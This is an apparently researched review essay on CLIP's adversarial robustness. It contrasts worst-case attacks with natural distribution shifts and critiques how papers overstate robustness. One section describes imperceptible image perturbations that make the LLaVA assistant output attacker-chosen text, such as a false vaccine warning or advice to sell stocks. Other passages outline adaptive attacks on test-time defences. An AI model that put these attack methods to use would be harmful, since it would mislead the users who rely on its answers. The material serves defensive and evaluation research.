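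*Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) relies on this kind of result. It reports that CLIP resists adversarial examples made for other models, and suggests that a company could protect CLIP by keeping attackers away from its weights and gradients. But an attacker can use another CLIP model as the substitute, because OpenAI and LAION have published the weights of many of them. *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (2023) tested whether attacks computed on some CLIP models also work on others, using photographs of food. Pictures computed on OpenAI's ViT-B/32 cut the accuracy of its much larger ViT-L/14 to 18.4%. Pictures computed on two of LAION's models at once, one of them the large H/14, cut the accuracy of each of the three OpenAI models in the test to 1.3% or less. Secrecy therefore does little to protect a private copy of CLIP or a close relative of it.

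### Writing the wrong answer on the picture

CLIP also has a weakness that attackers can exploit without gradients and that ordinary classifiers hardly share. If somebody writes "boathouse" across a photograph of a bald eagle, CLIP may label the image "boathouse". Goh and colleagues described this typographic attack in 2021, after finding neurons in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, so recognizing written words helps a model that learns from captions.

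Wang, Jia and colleagues printed a randomly chosen wrong class name at eight places on every ImageNet validation picture. The standard ResNet-50 still labelled 68.7% of the pictures correctly and gave the printed answer only 0.03% of the time. The CLIP ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 22.6%, and it gave the printed answer 40.4% of the time. On CIFAR-10's tiny pictures, with the word in four places, CLIP gave the printed answer 99.4% of the time. The standard network rarely chose the printed class there, but its accuracy also fell to 13.9% because the writing covers so much of each picture.

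A typographic attack falls outside the usual threat model because the letters change some pixels completely and anyone can see them. Wang, Jia and colleagues also chose the words and their positions independently of the model being tested, so the score is an average over the same fixed set of pictures for every model. A real attacker could try several words and positions and keep whichever worked, so CLIP's worst-case accuracy against writing is presumably even lower.

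The same broad training that made CLIP more accurate on drawings also taught it to read, so one ability may bring both the gain and the weakness. Replacing the prompts doesn't remove the weakness. Wang, Jia and colleagues searched automatically for better prompts, and the resulting classifiers were about as easy to fool as before, with writing or with small perturbations.

### Does a larger CLIP resist better?

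OpenAI's CLIP models differ in size and compute but not in training data. The four CLIP ResNets look as though size helps a great deal, as long as the attack is weak. Against the one-step attack on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, their accuracy rises steadily:

| CLIP model | One-step attack | BIM | Median smallest change on ImageNet (DeepFool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.3% | 0% | 0.0002 |
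| ResNet-101 | 45.7% | 0% | 0.0003 |
| ResNet-50x4 | 54.0% | 0% | 0.0003 |
| ResNet-50x16 | 62.8% | 0% | 0.0005 |

Under BIM the trend disappears. The last column avoids the floor effect and shows some improvement with size, though part of it may come from the larger models' higher ordinary accuracy. Even so, the largest model, which uses roughly sixteen times the compute of a ResNet-50, is easier to fool than the standard ResNet-50, whose median is 0.0020. Larger models also did no better against printed text. The ResNet-50x16 gave the printed answer on 50.2% of the ImageNet pictures, compared with 40.4% for the ResNet-50, although the two transformers were fooled less often than any of the ResNets.

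Under a one-step attack, plain CLIP can even appear more robust than a defended model. *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* reports that CLIP withstood such an attack better than XCiT-L12, an adversarially trained transformer from the RobustBench leaderboard. This is weak evidence of robustness, since the table shows that one-step attacks can be very misleading for CLIP in particular.

ViT-L/14, the largest CLIP vision transformer OpenAI released, fares no better under strong attacks. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, attacked it with the first two parts of AutoAttack on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. At 2/255 its accuracy was 0.0% on all of them except ImageNet-Sketch, where it was 0.1%.

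More training data alone doesn't seem to change this either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four CLIP models with the same ViT-L/14 architecture but different training datasets, and concludes that more data without quality control brings minimal benefit. Under some kinds of image masks, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs did better than one trained on a much larger dataset from the same project. However, all four datasets are large, and the perturbations include masks and style changes, so the comparison is only loosely about small changes to pixels.

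### Adversarial fine-tuning

What has raised CLIP's worst-case accuracy is training on attacked pictures. Standard adversarial training would turn CLIP into a classifier for a fixed list of classes and damage its ability to match pictures with arbitrary text. In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022), Mao and colleagues therefore kept the text in the training objective. Their method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), starts from the finished CLIP model and repeats three operations on a labelled dataset such as ImageNet:

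1. CLIP's text encoder turns each class name into an encoding, as in zero-shot classification.
2. PGD looks for the change to the picture, within the budget, that does most to pull it away from the right class name and towards the wrong ones.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the image encoder so that the changed picture matches the right name again.

If f_k(z) is the similarity between a picture z and the name of class k, and y is the right class, then the loss for a picture x is

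L = max over z within ε of x of −ln( e^(f_y(z)) / Σ_k e^(f_k(z)) )

Mao and colleagues report that this raised accuracy under attack by an average of more than 31 points on ImageNet and 15 datasets that the model hadn't trained on. But the perturbations were very small. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) gives the original training settings as two steps of PGD with ε = 1/255, a single brightness step, and *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023) objects that the method had been shown to work only against extremely small perturbations. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) retested TeCoA with AutoAttack and reports an average accuracy of only 26.6% over 16 datasets, even at 1/255.

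Schlarmann and colleagues got much better results from the same method by using ten steps of PGD, larger budgets and the larger ViT-L/14. They also identified a reason for its side effects. TeCoA protects the match between ImageNet's pictures and ImageNet's class names, and nothing in its loss stops the encoder from distorting everything else. Their alternative, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither labels nor text. It asks the new image encoder φ to give an attacked picture the encoding that the original encoder φ₀ gave the clean one:

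L = max over z within ε of x of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

If this loss were zero, the new encoder's output would match the old one's on every clean training picture, and no attack within the budget could change it. In practice the loss is well above zero, and the model's accuracy on clean pictures falls somewhat.

| Image encoder | Budget in training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet at 4/255 | 13 other sets, clean | 13 other sets at 2/255 | 13 other sets at 4/255 |
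|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | none | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Schlarmann and colleagues trained for two passes through ImageNet, which they estimate took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. Accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose from zero to more than 40% on the 13 other datasets. On clean images from those datasets, accuracy fell by 13 to 19 points with TeCoA and by 6 to 12 with FARE. ImageNet results alone would not reveal this loss, because TeCoA raises clean ImageNet accuracy at the smaller attack budget.

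The losses vary by dataset. On photographs of car models, plain CLIP scores 77.9% and TeCoA with the 4/255 budget scores 37.9%. On EuroSAT's satellite pictures, plain CLIP scores 62.6% and all four defended encoders score 26% or below.

FARE's small lead over TeCoA at 4/255 also depends largely on PCAM, one of the 13 datasets. Without it, FARE averages 31.0% and TeCoA 30.9%. The task in PCAM is to decide whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, so guessing gives about 50%. FARE with the 4/255 budget scores 50.0% on the clean pictures and 50.2% under attack, which is what a model would get by giving nearly every picture the same answer. Such a model would be useless for finding tumours, even though attacks would rarely change its answers.

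Later methods mostly try to keep more of the original CLIP. According to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), PMG-AFT also pulls the new model's predictions towards those of the original, and AdvFLYP trains on image-text pairs from the web instead of labelled pictures. The trade-off between robust and clean accuracy persists. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need* reports that its method has 23.8 points more robust accuracy than FARE but 3.4 points less clean accuracy.

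### Why people defend the image encoder

Many chat assistants that accept pictures process them with CLIP's image encoder. One open model, LLaVA, passes the encoder's output to a language model, which writes the answer. An attacker who controls the encoding can therefore control the text. Schlarmann and colleagues chose six target sentences, including a false warning about vaccines and an instruction to sell one's stocks, and altered 25 photographs for each. With perturbations of 2/255, which they judged completely invisible, LLaVA with plain CLIP produced the exact target every time.

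When they replaced the encoder with any of the four defended ones, the attack never succeeded at 2/255. At 4/255 it succeeded in 2.0% to 3.3% of cases against the encoders trained with the smaller budget and never against the others. They used 10,000 steps per picture because the attack was much less successful with 500, even on the undefended model. Swapping the encoder did not require retraining the language model, but it made LLaVA worse at ordinary tasks. Its accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 37.1% to 27.6% with FARE at 4/255, and to 20.7% with TeCoA.

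Resisting an attack that tries to force one exact sentence is much weaker than answering correctly under attack, because an assistant that describes the wrong scene still counts as resisting if it doesn't produce the attacker's sentence. When the attacker only tried to cause wrong answers to general questions about pictures, the accuracy of LLaVA with the same FARE encoder fell from 68.3% to 30.5% at 4/255.

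### Adversarial training from the start

CLIP first learns from 400 million pictures, and fine-tuning on ImageNet then exposes it to attacks on about 1.28 million. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) suspected that this made the defended models overfit to ImageNet, so they trained a new model, ΔCLIP, on attacked pictures throughout training. For each batch, PGD alters the images to match the wrong captions, and the image encoder learns to match the altered images with the right ones.

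Adversarial training typically takes five to ten times as much compute as ordinary training, so ΔCLIP was trained mostly on small images. It saw about 5.12 billion samples at 112 × 112 pixels with two steps of PGD, then 512 million at 224 × 224 with three, and finally 128 million at 336 × 336 with four. The perturbation budget was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last. The run took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

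They tested it with the same pair of attacks that Schlarmann and colleagues had used, on 1,000 pictures from each dataset. Each cell in this table gives accuracy on clean pictures, then accuracy under attack at 4/255:

| Test set | Plain CLIP (L/14, 336 pixels) | FARE (L/14, trained at 4/255) | ΔCLIP (H/14, 336 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% / 0% | 70.8% / 35.4% | 74.8% / 60.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.1% / 0% | 80.2% / 40.7% | 91.3% / 81.5% |
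| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.0% / 0% | 56.7% / 30.9% | 68.3% / 57.4% |
| ObjectNet | 71.7% / 0% | 43.9% / 9.7% | 63.3% / 42.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5% / 0% | 23.7% / 2.6% | 46.1% / 21.6% |
| Car models | 79.4% / 0% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 91.7% / 88.0% |
| Satellite pictures (EuroSAT) | 61.4% / 0% | 18.2% / 11.1% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

These are large gains. ΔCLIP labels more ImageNet-R pictures correctly under attack than FARE does without one, and its clean accuracy is close to plain CLIP's on ImageNet and higher on sketches. But it loses 31 points on ImageNet-A and 24 on EuroSAT's satellite pictures, where attacks reduce its accuracy to 5%, lower than random guessing among the ten classes would give.

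The comparison can't show how much of this comes from adversarial training, because ΔCLIP is also larger than the other models and was trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of over a billion image-text pairs, with machine-written captions mixed in and an additional captioning objective. The loss in clean accuracy is uncertain for the same reason. Measuring it would require comparing ΔCLIP with a model of the same size trained on the same data without attacks, which would probably beat OpenAI's smaller CLIP on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, ΔCLIP scores almost as high as a smaller open copy of CLIP (46.5%) trained on 400 million public pairs. So OpenAI's private training data may account for some of the 31-point difference.

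The comparison does show that adversarial training made the difference between some robustness and none, since larger plain CLIP models had no robustness at these budgets. Once training includes attacks, more data and a larger model may well help a good deal, and ΔCLIP's results are consistent with that.

Attacks on these models also look different. Wang, Xie and colleagues put ΔCLIP into LLaVA and trained the combined model on attacked pictures as well. They then tried to make it output a chosen sentence, using perturbations of up to 16/255. The altered pictures seemed to contain partial images of the words in that sentence. Apparently the easiest way to fool the defended model was to write on the picture, which brings back the typographic attack within an ordinary perturbation budget.

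### What the defended models lose on natural shifts

CLIP loses much of its advantage on natural shifts when it is fine-tuned to resist attacks. In the tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, TeCoA with the 4/255 budget scores 74.9% on clean ImageNet and 39.6% on ObjectNet. Plain CLIP of the same size scores 68.9% on ObjectNet, while the ResNet-101 in OpenAI's comparison scored 32.6%. By this rough comparison, the defended model has lost about four fifths of CLIP's lead over an ordinary classifier of similar ImageNet accuracy.

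In an April 2026 audit, *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues found the same tendency more widely. They tested 22 vision-language models, including four plain CLIP models and six "robust" ones, four trained with FARE and two with TeCoA. They used ImageNet-A, typographic attacks and a set of generated animal pictures. To make the pictures, they searched for descriptions, such as green dogs stretching on a foggy day, that led an image generator to produce images a classifier got wrong.

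Robust CLIP mostly did worse than plain CLIP on these sets. It averaged 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading labels physically attached. Jia and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning against computed perturbations doesn't generalise to natural variation and can make a model more vulnerable to it. SigLIP 2, a newer family of image-text models from Google, did best overall, and Jia and colleagues suggest that its more varied training data may be the reason. They didn't attack it with gradients, so its lead doesn't show how accurate it would be in the worst case.

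The paper calls all these pictures "natural adversarial" examples, but they are of different kinds. ImageNet-A belongs with the natural shifts, writing on a picture is an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients, and the animal pictures come from a search against a classifier. None of them is the kind of small perturbation that FARE and TeCoA train against, so the FARE and TeCoA models' failures on them don't contradict those models' robust accuracy at 4/255.

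The cause of the losses is less clear. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) finds that adversarial fine-tuning makes the image encoder orders of magnitude less sensitive to pixel changes, and argues that it also makes the encoder less expressive. This would explain why the models do badly on cluttered or unusual photographs. But all six robust models also had their encoders retrained on ImageNet, and adapting CLIP to ImageNet tends to reduce its effective robustness even without attacks. The audit can't separate the two causes, and it didn't include ΔCLIP, which was trained on varied web images and keeps much more of its accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

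### Defences that act when the picture arrives

Retraining CLIP takes a lot of compute and has side effects, so much recent work instead applies a defense to each picture before or during classification. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts these methods by whether they update the model's parameters during use. One simple method, test-time transformation ensembling (TTE), makes several altered versions of the picture, for example by flipping or cropping it, and combines CLIP's answers for them.

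*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* uses a counterattack instead. The defender assumes the attack has pushed the picture's encoding into what *ATAC* (2025), describing the method, calls a "toxic region". The defender tries to get it out by making small changes to the picture that move the encoding as far as possible from where the attack left it. This requires no labels and doesn't change the model's weights. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) develops the method by using several views of the picture to guide the counterattack.

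The reported scores are high for methods that need no training. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compares eight such defences on a CLIP model that scores 68.1% on clean ImageNet pictures and 0.6% under attack. With the best two defences, the model scores 60.7% and 60.0% under attack. With the counterattack method, it scores 35.8% under attack, and its clean accuracy falls to 54.7%. If the reported scores are accurate, the best of these defences do about as well as ΔCLIP with a tiny fraction of the compute.

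Reported gains from test-time defences shouldn't be taken at face value unless the attacker knew about the defence. *FPT-Noise* (2025) raises CLIP's average accuracy under attack by 52.4 points at a budget of 1/255, but it assumes that attackers have the model's weights and gradients and are "unaware of any Test-Time defense operations". They compute their changes against plain CLIP, and the defence then processes the result. This is a white-box attack on CLIP but closer to a transfer attack on the defended system, and it isn't adaptive in the sense that Athalye and colleagues require. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* likewise assumes that the attacker knows the deployed model's weights and gradients, which is not the same as letting the attacker target the counterattack. The word "adaptive" in the subtitle of *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* describes the defender's counterattack,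 not the attacker.

An adaptive attacker would take the defence into account when computing the attack. The attacker could look for a picture that CLIP still misclassifies after a counterattack of a few gradient steps, or average the gradient over many random draws if the defence uses random flips and crops. Athalye and colleagues used such averaging to break a defence that randomly resized and padded pictures just before an ordinary network classified them.

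Some of the newer defences may hold up better, and a method that stops attackers who don't know about it has some practical use. But these defences' scores are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, and without an attack on the whole system there is little basis for guessing how much lower the true figure is. The scores for ΔCLIP, TeCoA and FARE are also upper bounds, but they come from attacks on the model that gives the answer. Their defence is in the weights, so a gradient-based attack on the model also attacks the defence.

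## How published claims mix the two measures

Plain CLIP labels most ImageNet-R pictures correctly but labels almost nothing correctly under a strong attack. Whether it counts as robust depends on the test, and published papers often leave unclear which test they mean. Few papers state outright that a model that handles sketches will also withstand attackers. More commonly, a paper calls a fixed set of pictures an attack or treats a weak attack as the worst case, and later papers repeat the claim without its qualifications.

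### Photographs called adversarial

ImageNet-A is the test set on which CLIP scored 77.1% and a ResNet-101 scored 2.7%. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, describe how they built it:

1. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that a classifier has no excuse for confusing. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle counts as a serious error, while mixing up two similar breeds of terrier doesn't. They then downloaded pictures of these classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, relying on the labels that users had given them.
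2. They ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each picture. They deleted the picture if the networks got any crop right, or if either network gave the right class more than 15% confidence.
3. They kept at most 15 pictures of any one confusion, such as Persian cats mistaken for lynxes, so that the errors would be varied.
4. Graduate students picked out clear pictures that showed only one of the classes.

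The search for dragonflies started with 81,413 pictures. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students selected 80 of those. The full set has 7,500 pictures, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people label about 90% of them correctly.

This procedure includes a search against a model. The 15% threshold even makes the result resemble that of an adversarial attack, which usually leaves a network with little confidence in the right answer. For the two networks used for filtering, ImageNet-A is close to a worst-case test, since they fail on it by construction. But the search ended in 2019, and every later model gets the same 7,500 photographs. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that if an attacker's procedure doesn't depend on the defender's model, it only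 defines a distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. ImageNet-A is therefore a distribution shift for CLIP and any other model that wasn't used for filtering.

Scores on it have risen as one would expect for a fixed test. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. A ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, a ResNet-152 with redesigned internal blocks scored 22.4%, and a vision transformer called DeiT-base scored 28.2%. None of these models had any special protection against attackers. (Adversarial training lowered the ResNet-50's score to 1.68%, but both scores are so close to zero that the difference means little.)

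Small gains on ImageNet can accompany very large gains on ImageNet-A. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) report that a conventionally trained network scores 82.1% on ImageNet and 21.6% on ImageNet-A, while a much larger network of their own scores 85.8% and 52.7%. The larger network gains more than 8 points on ImageNet-A for each point on ImageNet. ImageNet-A excludes the images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, so a model whose errors differ from a ResNet-50's can classify many of the remaining images correctly.

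An adaptive version of ImageNet-A would rerun the filter on the model being tested. Any model that makes enough mistakes would score near zero on the resulting set, so the useful measure would be the share of candidate pictures that survive the filter. For the ResNet-50s, 11% of the dragonfly pictures survived. A better classifier would presumably leave fewer, but an attacker with enough photographs would still find some.

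Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have understood all this. They describe the pictures as unmodified, quote a definition of adversarial examples that requires an attacker's intent, and conclude that their test sets measure performance under distribution shift. The phrase "natural adversarial examples" has fared less well in other papers:

- *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) puts the phrase in quotation marks and explains that the images are natural and unmodified.
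- *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) also stresses that the images are unmodified, and describes the ResNet-50 filter.
- *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) calls ImageNet-A "a collection of adversarial images". It drops the word "natural" but still mentions that the images were selected to trick a ResNet-50.
- Goyal and colleagues call the set "ImageNet-Adversarial" and mention no filter when they introduce it, though they do add that its images are natural.

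None of these descriptions is exactly false, but someone who reads only that a model went from 20% to 50% on "ImageNet-Adversarial" will probably think that attacks on it fail more often. Clearer wording is easy to write. For example, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), which also covers ImageNet-A, contrasts its subject with adversarial robustness and describes its tests as "non-interactive benchmarks".

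### Six kinds of attack without an attacker

The confusion in ImageNet-A is mostly in the name, but it affects the main result of *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, by Zimmerli and colleagues (2025). They tested 36 vision models, including many versions of CLIP, with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They report that the attack success rate falls by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size.

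These figures average over six categories of attack:

| Category | What happens to the picture | How it depends on the model under test |
|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations | Random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness | Not at all |
| Geometric masks, version 1 | A semi-transparent pattern, modelled on those in online "prove you are human" tests, covers the picture | Not at all |
| Geometric masks, version 2 | The same idea with more adjustable patterns | Not at all |
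| COCO objects | Inserted objects | Not at all |
| ImageNet-C | Standard noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions | Not at all |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys and other renditions replace the photographs | Not at all |

The third column is the problem because nobody in this experiment searches for the hue, mask or object that a given model handles worst on a given picture. The first five categories are synthetic distribution shifts. ImageNet-R is a natural shift, and OpenAI used it as one when measuring CLIP's effective robustness.

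The way the paper scores ImageNet-R shows how a change of vocabulary can turn one measure into the other. An attack success rate is normally the share of correctly labelled pictures that the attack makes the model get wrong. A painting in ImageNet-R has no "unattacked" original, so that share can't be counted directly. For such cases Zimmerli and colleagues estimate the rate from accuracy on a substitute set of ordinary pictures:

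estimated attack success rate = (ordinary accuracy − accuracy on the altered set) / ordinary accuracy

If a model labels 90% of ordinary photographs correctly and 45% of the renditions, the formula gives an attack success rate of 50%. A paper on distribution shift would report the same two numbers as a 45-point drop in accuracy, with no mention of an attacker.

Zimmerli and colleagues state a threat model in which the attacker has no access to the model's architecture, weights or gradients, but may change the picture by any amount. They prefer visible changes that keep the picture's meaning because these expose a difference between people and machines that real attackers can exploit. For example, someone trying to get a harmful image past an automatic filter needs other people to recognise it but doesn't need the alteration to be invisible. To check that their masks keep the meaning, they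 had six people label masked pictures from ten easy classes. The people's accuracy stayed above 93% even with the heaviest mask, while the best models misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people could identify.

This is a sensible threat model, but it lets the attacker do more than the experiment tests. Someone who can only submit pictures and see the answers can still try one mask after another. Suppose three masks each fool a model on 30% of pictures. If no two masks work on the same picture, an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 90%, even though the average success rate per mask is 30%. The averages in the paper don't show how much the sets of fooled pictures overlap.

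Under the threat model, the attacker may also use transfer attacks, since there is no limit on what they may compute on other models. Perturbations computed on public CLIP models can fool another CLIP model almost every time, yet *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports an average attack success rate of 27.9% for CLIP and other contrastively trained models.

Zimmerli and colleagues use "adversarial fine-tuning" for what is ordinarily called data augmentation. They trained ResNet-50 networks on data in which half the pictures had masks over them, and they chose the masks without regard to the network. Adversarial training in the usual sense would have kept searching for masks that fooled the network. The networks learned to cope with masks of new shapes but not new colours, as one would expect if they had learned one particular shift.

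### What the average hides

The six categories also have less in common than a single average suggests. In an appendix, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* compares effective robustness on ImageNet-R with robustness to corruptions and to computed attacks. The correlations are 0.35 and 0.30, so each explains only about a tenth of the variation. A model can therefore improve its average by getting better at paintings while remaining just as easy to confuse with a mask. If somebody added a strong gradient-based attack as a seventh category, nearly every undefended model would score close to 100% on it, so their ranking would still depend mostly on the other six.

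The effect of training data is also much weaker than the 3.2 points suggest. Larger models usually have larger training sets, and among these 36 models the correlation between the two is 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fit both at once, they get

attack success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

In the joint fit, a tenfold increase in data lowers the success rate by only 0.46 points. Over the study's full range, from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the simple fit predicts an improvement of about 13.5 points and the joint fit predicts about 2. Most of the apparent effect of data may be an effect of model size.

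Zimmerli and colleagues defend reporting both versions because nobody trains a huge model on a tiny dataset in practice. That is a fair reason for someone who wants to predict how the next model will do, but a poor one for crediting the data, as a reader of the title is likely to do. In the abstract, they give the 3.2 points without the 0.46, though they list the six categories and warn that data quality, architecture and training objective matter more than raw scale. In the conclusion, they acknowledge that gradient-based attacks are still needed to find out whether the trends hold. The paper therefore contains nearly everything a careful reader needs, but its most quotable claim, that more data makes models more robust to adversarial attack, needs three qualifications to be accurate.

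### "Robust learners" and a very small attack

Earlier papers made similar claims about new architectures and new kinds of training data. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) compared vision transformers with BiT, Google's family of enlarged ResNets. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and can relate any patch to any other, while a ResNet mostly combines neighbouring pixels. Both families were trained on similar large datasets, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

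"Vision Transformers Are Robust Learners" bases the claim in its title mainly on six fixed test sets, including ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. The transformers did better on most of them. One scored 28.1% on ImageNet-A, which Paul and Chen describe as 4.3 times the accuracy of a comparable BiT network. Their appendix implies that this BiT network scored about 10.4%, which would make the ratio 2.7. The larger ratio fits a BiT network with about a seventh of the transformer's parameters. These results are evidence of better average-case robustness, and the abstract accurately describes them as results on corruptions, distribution shifts and natural adversarial examples.

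Paul and Chen also conclude from ImageNet-9, which swaps the backgrounds of objects, that the transformer is more robust to background changes than BiT. It is more accurate with random backgrounds, at 81.7% against 76.6%. But it is also more accurate with matching backgrounds, and effective robustness is meant to correct for this kind of head start. When the backgrounds change from matching to random, the transformer loses 6.8 points and BiT loses 4.6, so BiT is more robust by the measure the benchmark was designed for.

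Paul and Chen also ran PGD, an attack that adapts to the model. They used 100 photographs that a transformer and a BiT network both labelled correctly, with a perturbation budget of 0.002 on pixel values from −1 to 1. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, that is about a quarter of one brightness step, or roughly a thirtieth of the common 8/255 budget. An ordinary image file can't store so small a change. They reported that the transformer's loss rose more slowly than the BiT network's during the attack.

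Paul and Chen used this result to argue that the transformer scores better elsewhere because its loss varies smoothly around each picture. A tiny budget is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't give a robust accuracy. A test of worst-case robustness would have used a larger budget and several attacks, and counted how many of the 100 labels stayed the same. Wang, Jia and colleagues later attacked a standard ViT-B/16 with about the same ImageNet accuracy as the one Paul and Chen used, and at 8/255 its accuracy fell below 1%.

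The two results are compatible. It may well take a slightly larger perturbation to make a transformer fail than a ResNet. Paul and Chen cite earlier work by Shao and colleagues that found transformers better at resisting attacks. But a model can be more robust than a ResNet even if an attacker defeats it almost every time. The title shortens "more robust than a ResNet" to "robust", which suggests something much stronger.

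### Ten billion parameters and some altered holiday pictures

Goyal and colleagues at Meta use the word "robust" even more broadly. They trained SEER, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a billion random public Instagram pictures, without labels and without selecting for quality or subject. They conclude that it is "more robust, more fair, less harmful and less biased" than models trained on ImageNet or with labels.

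The evidence on distribution shift is good. Because they also trained a smaller SEER with the same architecture as an ordinary ImageNet network, part of the comparison holds the architecture fixed:

| Test set | Ordinary network, 693 million parameters | SEER, 693 million parameters | SEER, 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.1% | 84.5% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 21.6% | 43.6% | 52.7% |
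| ImageNet-R | 41.0% | 51.0% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.7% | 40.2% | 45.6% |
| ObjectNet | 44.1% | 54.3% | 60.2% |

Changing the training data and method raised accuracy by 10 to 22 points on the shifted sets but by only 2.4 points on ImageNet. Making the model about 14 times larger added another 5 to 9 points on the shifted sets. These results support the claim that increasing model size raises accuracy under distribution shift.

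Goyal and colleagues introduce a separate experiment on copy detection as a test of "the robustness of models to adversarial attacks". The task is to find the original of an altered picture. They used Copydays, a public collection with 157 originals, and added 10,000 unrelated pictures as distractors. The alterations include blur, insertions, and printing and rescanning. SEER's average precision was 90.6%, about 5 points above the previous best.

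People who repost forbidden pictures do make changes like these, so the test has some bearing on security. But the 90.6% is an average over the fixed set of edits in Copydays, which were made without SEER in mind. A person trying to evade a copy detector built on SEER would compute a change that moves the picture's encoding as far as possible from the original's while keeping the picture recognisable. Attacks of this kind defeat CLIP's image encoder, and neither the copy-detection test nor the shifted ImageNet sets give any reason to think that SEER would withstand them.

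### Did OpenAI overclaim?

Radford and colleagues were fairly careful in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. In their robustness results, they made claims about natural shifts and none about attackers.

OpenAI's announcement was looser. It used the term "robustness gap" without restating the distinction each time, and it listed ImageNet-A as "ImageNet Adversarial". A reader who doesn't know how ImageNet-A was built could easily conclude from CLIP's 77.1% that it resists more than three quarters of attacks. But OpenAI didn't hide CLIP's weakness, since its own researchers, Goh and colleagues, described the typographic attack within months of CLIP's release.

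The announcement's wording made it easy to make a mistake that the paper had avoided. Later authors could have checked the paper. In almost all the other documents here, too, the methods section describes the test correctly, and the exaggeration comes from a title, an abstract, a dataset's name or somebody else's summary.

Some of the confusion comes from the field's vocabulary. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of research on adversarial robustness, points out that robustness to attack has a precise mathematical definition, while robustness to distribution shift is more abstract. The review also suggests that the first can stand in for the second, though it acknowledges that this fails for many natural shifts. An author who writes only "robustness" can unknowingly make a claim that sounds as precise as the first and as broad as the second.

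### Are tiny perturbations the wrong threat?

Authors who prefer visible changes have a serious argument. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues reviewed the papers that proposed defences against small perturbations and found that well over fifty of them followed the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only by a small amount. They then looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make changes that people can't detect, and found no compelling example.

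Attackers usually have easier options. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but viewers will accept a picture that is cropped or filmed off a television. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. A spammer can write a message from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues therefore sort attackers by what they must preserve. Some must keep the content of a particular picture, some need only avoid looking suspicious, and some can submit anything.

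They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on such pictures makes this attack easier. The construction of ImageNet-A shows how well the attack can work, since the ResNet-50s used to build it misclassified about one in nine unaltered dragonfly photographs.

This argument justifies several of the choices described above. Zimmerli and colleagues didn't have to use a budget of 8/255, and the operator of an image filter may learn more from an experiment with masks than from one with invisible noise. The argument also makes natural shifts somewhat relevant to security, because a model with fewer ordinary errors leaves fewer for an attacker who makes little effort to find. CLIP's zero accuracy at 2/255 doesn't show that a given product is unsafe without an explanation of who would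 attack it and how.

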